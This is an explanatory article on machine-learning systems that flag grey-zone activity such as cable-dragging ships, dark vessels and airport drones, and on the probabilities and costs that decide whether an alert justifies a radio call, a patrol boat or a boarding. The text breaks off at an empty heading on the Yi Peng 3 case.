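# AI systems that detect hostile grey-zone activity and choose responses to it

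## What grey-zone activity is, and what these systems do

Grey-zone activity is hostile or coercive conduct by a state, or by people and companies acting for it, that falls short of clearly justifying a military response from the target. It can include dragging a ship's anchor across a cable or breaking into a ministry's computer network. Targeted governments collect far more data about such events than their analysts can read, so they use software, much of it now built on machine learning, to flag suspicious events, estimate who is behind them and propose a response. Some of that software also carries out the response.

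The cargo ship *Fitburg* dragged an anchor chain along the bed of the Gulf of Finland for about 130 km in December 2025 and damaged two telecommunications cables, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026). Meduza's *Luxembourg's only airport halted flights for hours after 'unauthorized drones' were detected* (2026) reports a similar disruption in the air on 18 September 2026. *Detect and Understand*, a study of intelligence work by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the foreign cyberattackers who made headlines in late 2020 and early 2021 worked from machines they had leased inside the United States, where the law limits what several American intelligence agencies may monitor. The study adds that Russia used people in Ghana and Nigeria to stir up political quarrels on social media during the 2020 American presidential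 election. Neither news report names a state behind the ship or the drones, so both are only suspected cases of grey-zone activity, as most cases are at first.

### A disputed term

Most writers who use the term place the grey zone between peace and war, but their definitions otherwise differ. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) emphasised the aggressor's purpose, which is to make gains that normally come with victory in war, such as territory, without the risks of fighting one. The UK Parliament's inquiry *Defence in the Grey Zone* used a definition that includes how such acts fall across the responsibilities of different parts of government. At a hearing of that inquiry in January 2025, the MP Calvin Bailey opened by remarking that there is no agreed definition.

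The US Congress tried to settle the matter by law, and ordered the intelligence agencies to write a common vocabulary. The result was the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024). Its drafters found that earlier definitions rested on undefined phrases such as "ordinary statecraft", and that analysts had stretched the label from nuclear weapons development to the theft of intellectual property. They then listed five factors that help to show whether an act belongs to a grey-zone campaign:

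- A state, or someone on its behalf, acts against another state or a multilateral institution.
- It intends to stay below the threshold of sustained combat.
- It intends to advance a political or security goal.
- It intends a physical or material effect, or a substantial change in the political status quo.
- It knowingly breaks international law or norms, or exploits their absence.

This list is hard to build a detector around because it depends on who sponsored the act and what that sponsor intended or knew, and radar can't measure either. Software can find a ship that slows down over a cable, but deciding whether that is grey-zone activity takes a further judgement, which the National Intelligence Council itself calls circumstantial.

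Some strategists would drop the term "grey zone" altogether. In *Blurred Lines*, Stoker and Whiteside (2020) argue that a state in armed conflict is at war, that any other state is at peace, and that a zone in between only confuses the two. They also object that the practice is old, since Nazi Germany subverted Austria and Czechoslovakia before taking them. This second objection is weak, because the intelligence agencies freely describe the grey zone as an old concept with a new name. The first is more serious. Stoker and Whiteside fear that people who describe ordinary rivalry in the language of war will respond with the tools of war, and if such people write a response system's list of options, the system could do the same.

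States also disagree about which acts are hostile. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the research institute RAND Europe noted that the term "grey zone" is absent from most Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean doctrine. According to the National Intelligence Council, leaders in those countries regard some grey-zone acts as routine statecraft and accuse Washington of the same behaviour. For example, China condemns American warships for sailing close to islands it has built in the South China Sea, which the United States calls lawful navigation. The American lexicon defines a military provocation as an operation whose main purpose is to elicit a response, create a sense of threat or "challenge control over an area". Taken literally, the quoted phrase could describe the American patrols. A system trained on one government's labels therefore learns that government's view of which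 acts are provocations.

### Ambiguity as the method

A grey-zone aggressor benefits from doubt, because the target cannot easily retaliate or win its allies' support while the event might still be an accident. *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, Diaz's response playbook for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes campaigns that proceed gradually and mimic crime or accidents, so that each incident stays below the point at which anyone would respond. Even brief doubt can be enough. CSIS notes that when soldiers without insignia appeared in Crimea in 2014, the confusion lasted just long enough for Russia to take the peninsula.

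Innocent events leave the defender with the same doubt. On the night of 5 August 2026, an unidentified flying object interrupted traffic at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany. The newspaper Die Welt later reported that investigators suspected a member of Russia's military intelligence service of handling the logistics of a planned attack there. On 27 November, a drone closed Cologne airport for about two hours, and the authorities offered no explanation. *Zboruri suspendate pe un aeroport din Germania, după apariția unei drone* (Ion, 2026) describes both incidents. An air traffic controller would have had little to distinguish them by at the time.

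Diaz distinguishes two problems that this ambiguity creates. The first is recognition, which means seeing that scattered incidents form a campaign when each one looks like crime or coincidence. The second is attribution, which means judging who is responsible, with some degree of confidence but seldom with certainty.

Recognizing grey-zone activity depends on links between incidents, and those links can mislead. In the autumn of 2026, Swedish authorities held a cargo ship near the island of Gotland, partly because other ships of the same company had come up in investigations of drones over Europe. They released it within a day, and UNN's *In Sweden, a Russian dry cargo vessel was detained* reports that no confirmed evidence tied the ship to any drone. The shared owner was a reason to investigate the ship, but only weak evidence that the ship itself was involved.

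Attribution can fail even when it is clear what happened. A Helsinki court found in November 2026 that the *Fitburg*'s captain and a crewman had acted intentionally, and sent both to prison. The men deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal. The finding of intent does not establish that a state was behind the act, and gCaptain reports no finding about a sponsor. Experts also disagree about larger cases. Diaz counts the wrecked Nord Stream gas pipelines among the damage from a Russian campaign in the Baltic, while German prosecutors have pursued Ukrainian suspects for the attack.

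Diaz tells planners to tackle recognition before attribution and warns that the delays add up. CSIS instead divides the work into detecting hostile acts and understanding the strategy behind them. It insists that the two must run together, because analysts cannot tell where to look without some idea of what an adversary wants. The CSIS approach seems closer to how detection software works, since someone has to decide in advance which patterns count as suspicious. But CSIS concedes that analysts who start from a poor theory of the adversary end up cherry-picking the signs that fit it.

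### The loop, with a tanker

An invented case illustrates the stages. On a winter night, a loaded tanker leaves a port in a large state and sails down a narrow gulf past a smaller state. It flies the flag of a distant island country, and nobody can trace its owner. Like other ships of its size, it carries an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts its identity and position by radio. At ten past two, the broadcasts stop. Shore radar continues to track the ship, which slows from 11 knots to 5 as it passes over an undersea data cable that is still working.

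The tanker may be about to drop its anchor. It may also have a broken transponder and a failing engine, or a captain who is hiding a sanctioned cargo and has no interest in cables at all. The smaller state, called the coastal state from here on, now goes through a sequence of steps:

1. Sensors collect data. Receivers ashore log the gap in the AIS signal, the radar supplies the track, and a satellite may supply a picture.
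2. Software compares the ship's behaviour with what is normal on that route and raises an alert, a signal that something may be hostile before anyone has judged it. If the cause turns out to be innocent, the alert was a false alarm.
3. Analysts, with or without software, judge who is responsible and what they want. Estimating an actor's goal and plan from what it does is called intent inference.
4. A decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends options, draws up a list: hail the ship by radio, send an aircraft to look, send a patrol boat, board.
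5. Someone chooses, or the software does.
6. The coastal state acts. Say it sends the patrol boat.
7. The other side reacts. The captain may answer the radio and apologise, or he may speed up; the large state may protest, or send a warship to escort the next tanker.

The sensors pick up that reaction and the sequence starts again, forming a loop. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a mistake in the alert can affect what the patrol boat does. The reaction also needs careful interpretation, because the coastal state partly caused it. A tanker's crew may speed away from a patrol boat because they are guilty or because they are frightened. Sometimes a state takes an action, called a probe, mainly to see what happens next. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built its COMPASS programme around this idea.

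In the nearest real case, the loop had run and the authorities had the ship and the broken cables, but it was still unsettled who could try the crew. The tanker *Eagle S* damaged five cables in the Gulf of Finland on 25 December 2024, and Finland put three of its crew on trial. The Helsinki court dismissed the case, holding that jurisdiction lay with the ship's flag state or the defendants' home countries, and prosecutors appealed, according to Digi24's *Un căpitan rus şi un membru azer al echipajului unui cargobot, condamnaţi*.

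### How much the software does alone

At the lowest degree of automation, the system recommends a response, such as sending a patrol boat, and nothing happens until an officer agrees. Engineers often call this keeping a person in the loop.

A system with a person on the loop acts unless somebody stops it. It might announce that a surveillance drone will take off in sixty seconds, then launch it if the officer does not cancel. No reply counts as approval, so human control depends on whether the officer is at the desk and has understood the message.

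When people are out of the loop, the system acts alone and they learn of it afterwards. The most familiar examples come from network defence, where software blocks a suspicious connection at once because an intruder could do the damage before anyone read a warning. An automated response is any action that software takes without a person approving that particular action, so the term covers both the drone that nobody cancelled and the blocked connection.

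A system can have a different degree of autonomy for each action. The same installation might block connections without approval, launch a drone unless told otherwise, and only recommend boarding a ship. Asking whether a government's system is "autonomous" is therefore not enough without also asking which actions it may take and what each could set off.

### How a response can escalate

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a line at least one side cares about. It is deliberate when the actor intends to cross that line. For example, the large state escalates deliberately if it orders a warship to fire warning shots at the patrol boat to make the next inspection too dangerous to attempt.

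Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. For example, the coastal state boards the tanker as a police matter, as it would board a smuggler's ship. The large state takes the boarding for the start of a blockade and sends its navy.

Accidental escalation comes from an event that nobody chose. For example, a patrol boat's steering might fail so that it rams a tanker, or a software fault might misdirect a jamming signal and disable a passing warship's navigation.

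Automated systems need different remedies for accidental and inadvertent escalation. Engineers can reduce accidents by testing for faults. Testing does much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, which a system can cause while working exactly as its designers intended if they misjudged how the other government would read the act. That government does not take part in the tests, and it cannot tell from outside whether the act was planned, a misjudgement or the result of a bug.

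### Why governments want such systems, and the main worry

The case for these systems starts with the growing volume of data. CSIS estimated that the world's data grew more than thirtyfold over roughly the decade to 2021, and aggressors deliberately hide weak signals in it. A defender that is slow to recognize those signals loses its chance to respond. After an anchor severed the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in 2023, the ship involved reached Russian waters before the authorities acted. Diaz attributes this to the lack of an agreed response and says there were enough ships. He expects AI tools that combine vessel tracks, satellite images and drone reports to dramatically speed up the recognition of campaigns. The Balticconnector case only partly supports him, because faster detection would not have given the authorities an agreed response.

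The main worry is that a system will act quickly on an uncertain judgement. Diaz acknowledges that attribution often yields only probabilities, and warns that an excessive response risks unintended escalation. The evidence that would correct a mistake can also arrive long after the moment to act. Oslo's airport closed in September 2025, apparently because of drones. Norwegian police ended their investigation on 6 November because they had too little evidence that any drones had been there, according to UA.News' *Flights were suspended at a German airport due to an unidentified drone*.

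## How suspicious ships, drones and cable disturbances are flagged

Probably nobody ashore is watching the tanker when its broadcasts stop at ten past two. Tracking systems follow more than a million ships worldwide, according to *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026), a survey of automated monitoring, and no staff could check them all by hand. Software therefore does the first sorting by assembling raw signals into tracks, comparing each track with a rule or with ordinary traffic, and showing the odd ones to an analyst.

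### Ship tracks

Software joins a ship's successive AIS messages, which also give its speed and course, into a track and often fills the gaps between them with straight lines. *Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (Ramirez-Torres, Macias-Guarasa and colleagues, 2025) examined ten days of AIS data from the sea off Zeebrugge in Belgium. International guidance recommends a report at least every 30 seconds for most moving ships, but 88% of these ships reported only every one to three minutes. At the average speed there, a ship moves about 315 metres in a minute. Because such long intervals are common, a detector must wait more than two minutes before it treats a ship's silence as a real gap.

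The simplest way to flag a track is with a rule. An engineer defines a suspicious pattern, and the software raises an alert whenever a track fits it. *A Distributed Acoustic Sensing Dataset for Vessel Detection and Localization* (Ramirez-Torres, Macias-Guarasa and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Spanish company that starts closer tracking of any ship within 1,000 metres of a cable. The coastal state might use a stricter rule that flags a ship only if its transponder has been silent for ten minutes and it is moving at less than 6 knots within 1,000 metres of a cable. At 5 knots, the tanker needs about 13 minutes to cross the 2 km strip around the cable. If it went silent at the edge of the strip, the alert would come with only about three minutes of the crossing left. Another rule might flag a slow zigzag, such as three crossings of the same cable within an hour.

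When a rule raises an alert, an officer can see at once which condition triggered it and explain it to a captain or a court. But rules only detect behaviour that someone anticipated, and a captain who knows the thresholds can stay just outside them.

The alternative is to model normal traffic and score how far each track departs from it. One kind of model estimates, at every step, how probable the ship's next position is given where it has been. It then adds up the surprise:

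score = −Σ log₂ p(next position | track so far)

A move that half of all ships make at that point adds 1 to the score, while a move made by one ship in a thousand adds about 10. The software raises an alert when the total, usually divided by the length of the track, passes a threshold.

An autoencoder can also score how unusual a track is. It is a neural network that compresses a track into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on ordinary voyages, it rebuilds ordinary tracks well and strange ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the score. This can catch a track, such as a zigzag, whose individual readings are normal but whose sequence is odd.

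Whether a ship's behaviour is unusual also depends on the ship. Five knots is normal for a trawler with its nets out but strange for a loaded tanker in a shipping lane. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reports better detection when the model takes account of the vessel's type and navigational status (such as under way or at anchor). Even a standard autoencoder gave more relevant results with separate thresholds for different contexts. The paper also reports an 86% overlap between the anomalies that two of its models found. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since both models could be wrong about the same ship.

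The published test closest to the tanker's case comes from the Baltic. Oliva, Tomei and Setola (2026), in *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps*, laid a net of 2,284 points over navigable water and joined neighbouring points wherever a straight line between them stayed clear of land. They divided the distance each ship sailed by the distance along the net, so a ship that sailed 126 km where the net gives 120 km would have a ratio of 1.05. They also measured each ship's changes of speed and heading, its loitering, the time it spent near a submarine cable and its average speed there. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labelled each voyage normal or anomalous.

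On voyages held back for testing, the model caught 122 of 171 anomalies (71%) and wrongly flagged 38 of 172 real voyages (22%). That many false alarms would be hard to manage on a busy route. A higher threshold would reduce them, but the model would then miss more anomalies.

The first figure needs more caution because the anomalies were artificial. Real labelled examples are scarce, so Oliva and colleagues distorted real voyages by computer. A real saboteur's voyage may look quite different. In the cable-related distortions, the ship roughly doubled its speed within 500 metres of a cable, whereas the tanker slows down. The model also scores whole voyages, which suits later review better than live monitoring. The researchers call their results a controlled stress test and say the method still needs checking against independent real anomalies.

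Their work received funding from VIGIMARE, an EU project on protecting undersea infrastructure. The European Commission traces that project to AI-ARC, a safety tool for Arctic waters that looked for icebergs, drifting oil and ships in distress. AI-ARC could already flag a ship that unexpectedly slowed down or drifted off course, and after the Nord Stream explosions its developers realised that the same function could help guard cables. However, a ship in distress can move in the same way as one threatening a cable, so its track alone may not be enough to tell which it is.

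### Ships that do not broadcast

If a tanker's transponder stops transmitting within range of shore radar, the radar still shows the ship, and the coastal state only has to notice that the signal is missing. Beyond that range, the state needs a satellite. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send microwave pulses at the sea and build images from the echoes, which works at night and through cloud. Steel hulls appear as bright spots in the images, and a neural network finds the spots and estimates each ship's type and size.

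Many small boats are not required to carry AIS. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) therefore estimates each ship's class and tonnage to decide whether it should have a working transponder, then searches the AIS records for a match.

To find that match, software must work out where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed. Suppose the satellite passes at 2:40, half an hour after the tanker's last message. At a speed between 5 and 11 knots, the tanker has covered between 4.6 and 10.2 km. A large ship in that part of the lane is probably the tanker. A large ship that fits no known track goes on a list of "dark" vessels to investigate.

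Satellites can also locate some silent ships by their other radio emissions, such as navigation radar. In *NATO Can't Count Its Way to Maritime Superiority* (2026), Matthew Van Wagenen, a retired American general who oversaw operations and intelligence at NATO's military headquarters, says that radio location, SAR and automated pattern analysis have made the tracking of surface ships something anyone can buy. He was writing about warships, but tankers are no harder to see. *DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) describes software that combines radar images, optical images and gaps in AIS tracks into one probability that a vessel is dark, and records the reasoning. It is a reference design, so it shows how the parts fit together but gives little evidence of how well a coastguard could rely on them.

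*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024), the best-known measurement of untracked shipping, compared satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with public AIS data. It found that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking, and that 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity was also missing. Many of those ships broke no rule, so a missing signal is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence when a large tanker was broadcasting an hour earlier.

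Satellite radar can image a given stretch of water only when a satellite passes over, and waves can produce echoes that look like ships. If no satellite is due until morning, the coastal state will have no satellite image from the few minutes when the tanker crosses the cable.

### Listening through the cable

A fibre-optic cable can fill that gap by acting as a line of microphones. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument at one end of the fibre sends laser pulses into it, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter some of the light back. Sound from a ship stretches or squeezes the fibre, which changes the phase of the returning light. The delay between pulse and return shows where along the cable this happened.

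Ramirez-Torres and colleagues tested the method on about 2.5 km of a 28 km cable off Zeebrugge, which is buried a few metres under the seabed and has a sensing point about every 10 metres. For each ten-second window, they measured the sound energy in each of 100 frequency bands between 4 and 98 hertz. A set of decision trees then classified whether a ship was within 1,000 metres, and the system took a majority vote over about 90 seconds. A second model estimated the ship's distance.

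The detector recognised 80% of the windows in which a ship was within 1,000 metres, and wrongly reported a ship in about 5% of the others. Its distance estimates were off by 141 metres on average. The researchers highlight an F1 score above 90%, which combines how many ships the system finds with how often its detections are right. That score includes the many windows with no ship nearby, and it falls to 84% for windows with a ship.

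These are among the better field measurements available, since they come from ten days of real traffic and 745 different ships. But the study took the ships' true positions from AIS, so if the cable correctly detected a ship with its transponder off, the test would count that as a false alarm. The study therefore could not directly measure detection of such ships, which is one of the main reasons to use the method. The results probably apply to them too, because a ship makes the same noise with its transponder on or off. It is less certain that the results apply to other cables, because the seabed, burial depth and background noise differ.

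Even perfect detection of nearby ships would not identify the hostile ones. The test stretch of cable crosses a dredged channel into a harbour, and a ship was within 1,000 metres in about 30% of the windows. A detection becomes useful when software compares it with AIS data and finds engine noise where no ship is broadcasting.

Another approach is to detect disturbance of the cable itself. Fioravanti, Mazzá and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing*, model the cable as a stretched string that currents and waves keep shaking. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing system through noisy measurements, predicts how the cable should deform. The software compares this prediction with the measured deformation and raises an alert if the difference is too large for ordinary noise to explain. This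 could reveal an anchor pulling at the cable even if no sensor had detected the ship. So far the evidence comes from simulations.

### Drones

Drones leave no AIS track, so airports and military bases rely mainly on radar, radio receivers and microphones. Radar software joins successive echoes into a track and estimates the object's size and speed. A small drone's echo is about as strong as a bird's, but its propellers make the echo's frequency flutter rapidly, which a classifier can learn to recognise. The software then gives each track a probability of being a drone. Radar can still miss a drone that flies low behind buildings.

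Radio receivers scan the frequencies that drones use for control and video. Software compares the signals they pick up with a library of signals from known models, and several receivers together can locate the drone and sometimes its pilot. The result is often more specific than radar's because it can include the drone's model. But the receivers can't detect a drone that follows a programmed route without transmitting.

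Acoustic systems detect drones by comparing sound from microphones with recordings of propellers and motors, and an array of microphones can also show the drone's direction. They work without a radio signal from the drone, but wind and traffic drown out its sound, and the range is short, often a few hundred metres.

An airport can reduce false alarms by requiring two kinds of sensor to detect the same drone, but it will then ignore a radio-silent drone that only the radar detects. Stored sensor data also helps after an incident. A recorded radar track or radio signal, for example, might have settled whether there were any drones at Oslo's airport.

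### From several signals to one score

The coastal state in the gulf now has several weak signals about one tanker. *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023), written after the Nord Stream explosions, argues for combining underwater and surface sensors with intelligence and other context, and lists several mathematical ways to do it. The easiest to follow is the Bayesian method, which weighs each signal by how much more often it occurs when a ship is hostile than when it is innocent. The numbers below are invented.

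| Signal | Share of hostile passes | Share of innocent passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS goes silent within receiver range | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Ship halves its speed over the cable | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Nobody can trace the owner | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Cable picks up no anchor sound | 45% | 90% | 0.5 |

If the signals are independent, the software can multiply the ratios (10 × 20 × 3 × 0.5 = 300). The combination is then 300 times as common among hostile passes as among innocent ones. An absence of evidence should lower the score, as in the last row, but a system that only adds points for suspicious signs would leave it out.

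The weak assumption is that the two signs are independent. A power failure could both silence a ship's transponder and slow its engine. Suppose 3% of all innocent ships halve their speed, but 15% of those that fall silent do. If 60% of hostile ships halve their speed whether silent or not, the second ratio drops from 20 to 4 and the total from 300 to 60. The first total was too high because it counted one cause twice. The designer's estimates of such overlaps can matter as much as the quality of the sensors.

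The probability that the tanker is hostile also depends on how rare hostile ships are, so neither total is that probability. The rarer hostile ships are, the less likely it is that a flagged ship is hostile.

### Systems in use and on order

NATO's maritime headquarters already uses Mainsail every day to flag suspicious ships. The alliance's research centre in La Spezia, Italy, built the software, which draws on satellite images, sonar and underwater sensors, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Mainsail* (2025). It learns patterns of ordinary traffic and flags suspicious ship tracks without an operator, according to SWZ Maritime's *NATO uses AI to protect undersea cables* (2025). NATO CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations* still calls it an operational prototype. The same page reports that in a 2025 sea trial, Mainsail used a single underwater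 microphone to give operators real-time estimates of the distance to several ships, but the page gives no error figures.

The centre has also tested anchor detection off the Danish island of Bornholm, where fixed seabed sensors picked up the impact of a heavy weight used in place of an anchor. Mainsail combined the sound with ship tracks and raised an automatic alert, according to NATO CMRE's *NRV Alliance detects undersea threats in Baltic first*. The test shows that the system can work, but not how often it would miss a real anchor or mistake another noise for one. If it proves reliable, it could detect a dragging anchor much sooner. The *Fitburg* dragged its chain for about 130 km, which takes seven hours at 10 knots.

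Nordic Warden is a British-led operation of the Joint Expeditionary Force, a military partnership of ten northern European countries. In its first run, in June 2024, participants sent ships and aircraft to watch "Vessels of Interest", according to the force's *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024). The force activated it again around New Year 2025, after damage to the Estlink 2 power cable. The UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* explains that AI uses AIS and other data to calculate the risk from each vessel entering any of 22 areas. If the system finds a potential risk, it tracks the ship in real time and warns member states and NATO allies.

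Staff have registered specific ships of Russia's shadow fleet, which carries oil in defiance of sanctions, so that the system can monitor them closely. Ruitenberg (2025), in *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia's shadow fleet*, cites an estimate of 591 tankers in that fleet. Registration makes sense when analysts cannot watch every ship, but it means that a ship can draw attention for belonging to the fleet before it has done anything. The British statement does not cover how the system calculates risk or how often its warnings have been right, so outsiders cannot judge its accuracy.

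In a public trial of Ireland's Sea-Scan in October 2025, the naval ship *William Butler Yeats* switched off its AIS and sailed slowly in a zigzag over a working cable between Dublin and Holyhead. Sea-Scan used the cable itself as the sensor and detected the ship on every pass, The Irish Times reports. When the crew tried to hide a smaller boat behind the ship, Sea-Scan distinguished the two. It also detected the ship dropping anchor near the cable.

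The trial closely resembles the tanker's case, but it involved one known naval ship on one day, and the newspaper reports neither the number of passes nor the false-alarm rate. A system could detect every pass and still raise frequent false alerts over fishing boats. The trial was also not yet a warning service, and Trinity College Dublin's *Sea-Scan wins Defence Innovation Challenge* says the team will now develop its real-time detection system. Ireland has a strong reason to want one because it has too few sailors to send more than two of its eight naval ships to sea at a time.

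Britain's Atlantic Bastion, which is mostly still on order, is mainly meant to find Russian submarines. The UK government's *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia*, published in December 2025, describes it as a network of crewed and uncrewed vessels, aircraft and AI-assisted acoustic sensors that would also protect cables. Government and industry had by then committed £14 million to testing. The Royal Navy (2026) reported successful demonstrations of seabed acoustic sensors and uncrewed boats in April.

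Atlantic Net is the programme's first phase. Janes places it in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the UK, which Russian submarines cross to reach the Atlantic. Under the plan in the Ministry of Defence's *Project Cabot* (2025), a contractor owns and operates the equipment, algorithms sort the sound recordings, and navy staff analyse what remains. That notice estimated a value of £20 million before tax and a start in September 2025. The government announced a £90 million agreement with the company Ocean Infinity on 10 November 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables*. *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the government expects Atlantic Net to operate from 2027, so it has no operational record to assess yet.

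Governments in the western Pacific use similar methods to detect suspected Chinese activity. Taiwan's coast guard announced in early 2025 that it was closely watching 52 Chinese-owned ships that sail under other countries' flags, a watch list much like Nordic Warden's register. In 2023, Canada agreed to let the Philippines use its Dark Vessel Detection system, which uses satellites to find ships that have switched off their AIS. The length of a watch list and the number of dark ships found do not measure a system's detection rate, because they do not show how many hostile ships it missed.

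Allied forces have reportedly detected hostile activity in time to interrupt it at least once. Van Wagenen recounts that American, British and Norwegian forces tracked Russian deep-sea units near Svalbard in the spring of 2026 as they rehearsed a way of disabling undersea cables. The allies confronted the Russian vessels, which left before finishing. Van Wagenen credits early detection, but does not say whether the first alert came from an algorithm, a sonar operator or an intelligence tip.

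## How often an alert is wrong, and when it justifies acting

The tanker's behaviour is about 60 times as common among hostile passages as among innocent ones, but hostile passages are so rare that the tanker is still almost certainly harmless. The coastal state therefore has to estimate how likely an alert is to be right, and decide how likely that must be to justify each possible response.

### Counting the false alarms

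Suppose that ships pass over the cable 10,000 times a year and that 2 of those passages are hostile. These figures are invented, like the others in this calculation. The base rate, which is the share of all observed events that are in fact hostile, is then 0.02%. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of hostile passages and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. An average year then brings:

- true alerts: 2 × 90% = 1.8
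- false alarms: 9,998 × 1% ≈ 100

share of alerts that are right = 1.8 / (1.8 + 100) ≈ 1.8%

Only about one alert in 57 concerns a hostile ship. People who hear that a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent ships often conclude that 99% of its alerts are correct. They are confusing the share of innocent ships that trigger an alert with the share of alerts that come from innocent ships.

Catching more of the hostile ships would hardly make the alerts more reliable. If the detector caught all of them, still only 2% of its alerts would be right, whereas with a tenth as many false alarms, about 15% would be. For half its alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent ship in about 5,500. Published detectors have much higher false-alarm rates. The Baltic model that Oliva and colleagues tested flagged 22% of real voyages, which at the same threshold would mean about 2,200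 false alarms a year over this cable.

Before anyone looks at the tanker's behaviour, the odds that its passage is hostile are 2 to 9,998. Multiplying by the ratio of 60 makes them 120 to 9,998, a probability of about 1.2%. Even the inflated ratio of 300, which came from counting one cause twice, would have given less than 6%.

### Adding a second sensor

The coastal state could wait until a second sensor also flags a passage before it treats the alert as serious. If that sensor is as good as the first and independent of it, both will flag 1.62 hostile passages a year (2 × 90% × 90%) and about one innocent passage (9,998 × 1% × 1%). An alert from both is then right about 62% of the time. But the state catches 81% of hostile passages instead of 90%.

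Independence here means that when one sensor raises a false alarm, the other is no more likely than usual to raise one. Real sensors seldom meet this condition because the same innocent event can mislead both. A failing engine slows a ship, which radar detects, and also changes the noise that a cable picks up. A storm clutters the radar picture and shakes the seabed. Two programs trained on the same AIS records may share blind spots, and an analyst who has already seen the first alert may read the second sensor's data more suspiciously.

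Even a modest overlap between the two sensors' false alarms removes most of the benefit of requiring both to agree. If the second sensor also flags one in five of the innocent ships that the first has flagged, 20 false alarms remain each year instead of one, and a joint alert is right only about 7.5% of the time. Separate accuracy figures for the two sensors would not reveal this, so engineers have to run both on the same innocent ships and count how often they are wrong together.

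### When an alert justifies acting

A low probability can still justify a response if the response is cheap and the possible loss is large. Let p be the probability that the ship is hostile, F the cost of responding to an innocent act, and M the cost of leaving a hostile one unanswered. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the money and goodwill are wasted only if the ship is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is the cheaper choice when

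(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

With invented costs, the thresholds for three responses look like this:

| Response | F | M | Respond if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio call | €1,000 | €10 million | 0.01% |
| Patrol boat | €100,000 | €10 million | 1% |
| Boarding | €5 million | €10 million | 33% |

An alert that is right 1.8% of the time justifies calling the ship and sending a patrol boat, but not boarding. Over a year, boarding every flagged ship would cost innocent traffic and the state about €500 million to prevent €18 million of damage. If a second sensor whose errors are independent of the first's also flagged the ship, the probability that the alert is right would be 62%, which is high enough to justify boarding as well.

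The table overstates the value of the radio call, because a determined saboteur can ignore it. M should include only the loss that a response would prevent. If a call turned back one hostile crew in ten, its M would be €1 million and its threshold 0.1%, which is still far below 1.8%. The call also produces new evidence, because the captain either answers or stays silent, and the officer can then recalculate p before doing anything more expensive.

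The threshold for boarding depends heavily on the cable, as two cases from the Gulf of Finland show. The operation against the tanker *Eagle S* cost Finnish police about €1.39 million extra, mostly for overtime and working-time compensation over Christmas, according to LB.ua's *Yle* (2026). The owners of the damaged Estlink 2 power cable are claiming about €105 million for repairs and lost income, according to Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. If F is €1.39 million and M is €105 million, the threshold is only 1.3%. In the *Fitburg* case, the court awarded about €1.9 million for surveying and repairing the cables, according to Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*. With the same F and an M of €1.9 million, the threshold rises to 42%.

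The police bill excludes other agencies' costs and the cost of any delay to an innocent ship, and no court has yet upheld the €105 million claim. The largest omission from these sums is the risk of a confrontation with another state. If a mistaken boarding had a 1% chance of causing a crisis that cost €10 billion, F would rise by €100 million and the boarding threshold in the table would rise from 33% to 91%. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, so the threshold for boarding is far less certain than the threshold for a radio call.

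Diaz advises governments to decide in advance how probable deliberate state action must be to trigger each response, instead of waiting for proof that would satisfy a court. He also wants responses to be reversible where possible, so that governments can act early. Both suggestions fit the rule, since a reversible response usually has a lower F. But a coastguard trying to save a cable may not need to know the crew's intent, because a careless crew's anchor does the same damage as a saboteur's. For an order to raise the anchor, p should therefore be the probability that the anchor is down. Intent matters much more when a government wants to prosecute the crew or punish the state behind them.

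### What usually damages cables

A broken cable is also weak evidence of hostility. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that 150 to 200 faults occur worldwide each year. It attributes roughly 70 to 80% of them to accidental human activity, mostly fishing and anchoring. Natural hazards, abrasion and equipment failure account for most of the rest. The accidental share may include some sabotage, because an anchor does the same damage whether or not someone dropped it on purpose.

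Investigators can rule out sabotage soon after boarding a suspected ship. In January 2025, Swedish authorities seized the cargo ship *Vezhen* after damage to a cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland. They released it a week later. According to The Record, prosecutors ruled out sabotage and blamed bad weather, deficient equipment and poor seamanship. Three other Baltic cases have been harder to settle.

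### The *Yi Peng 3*

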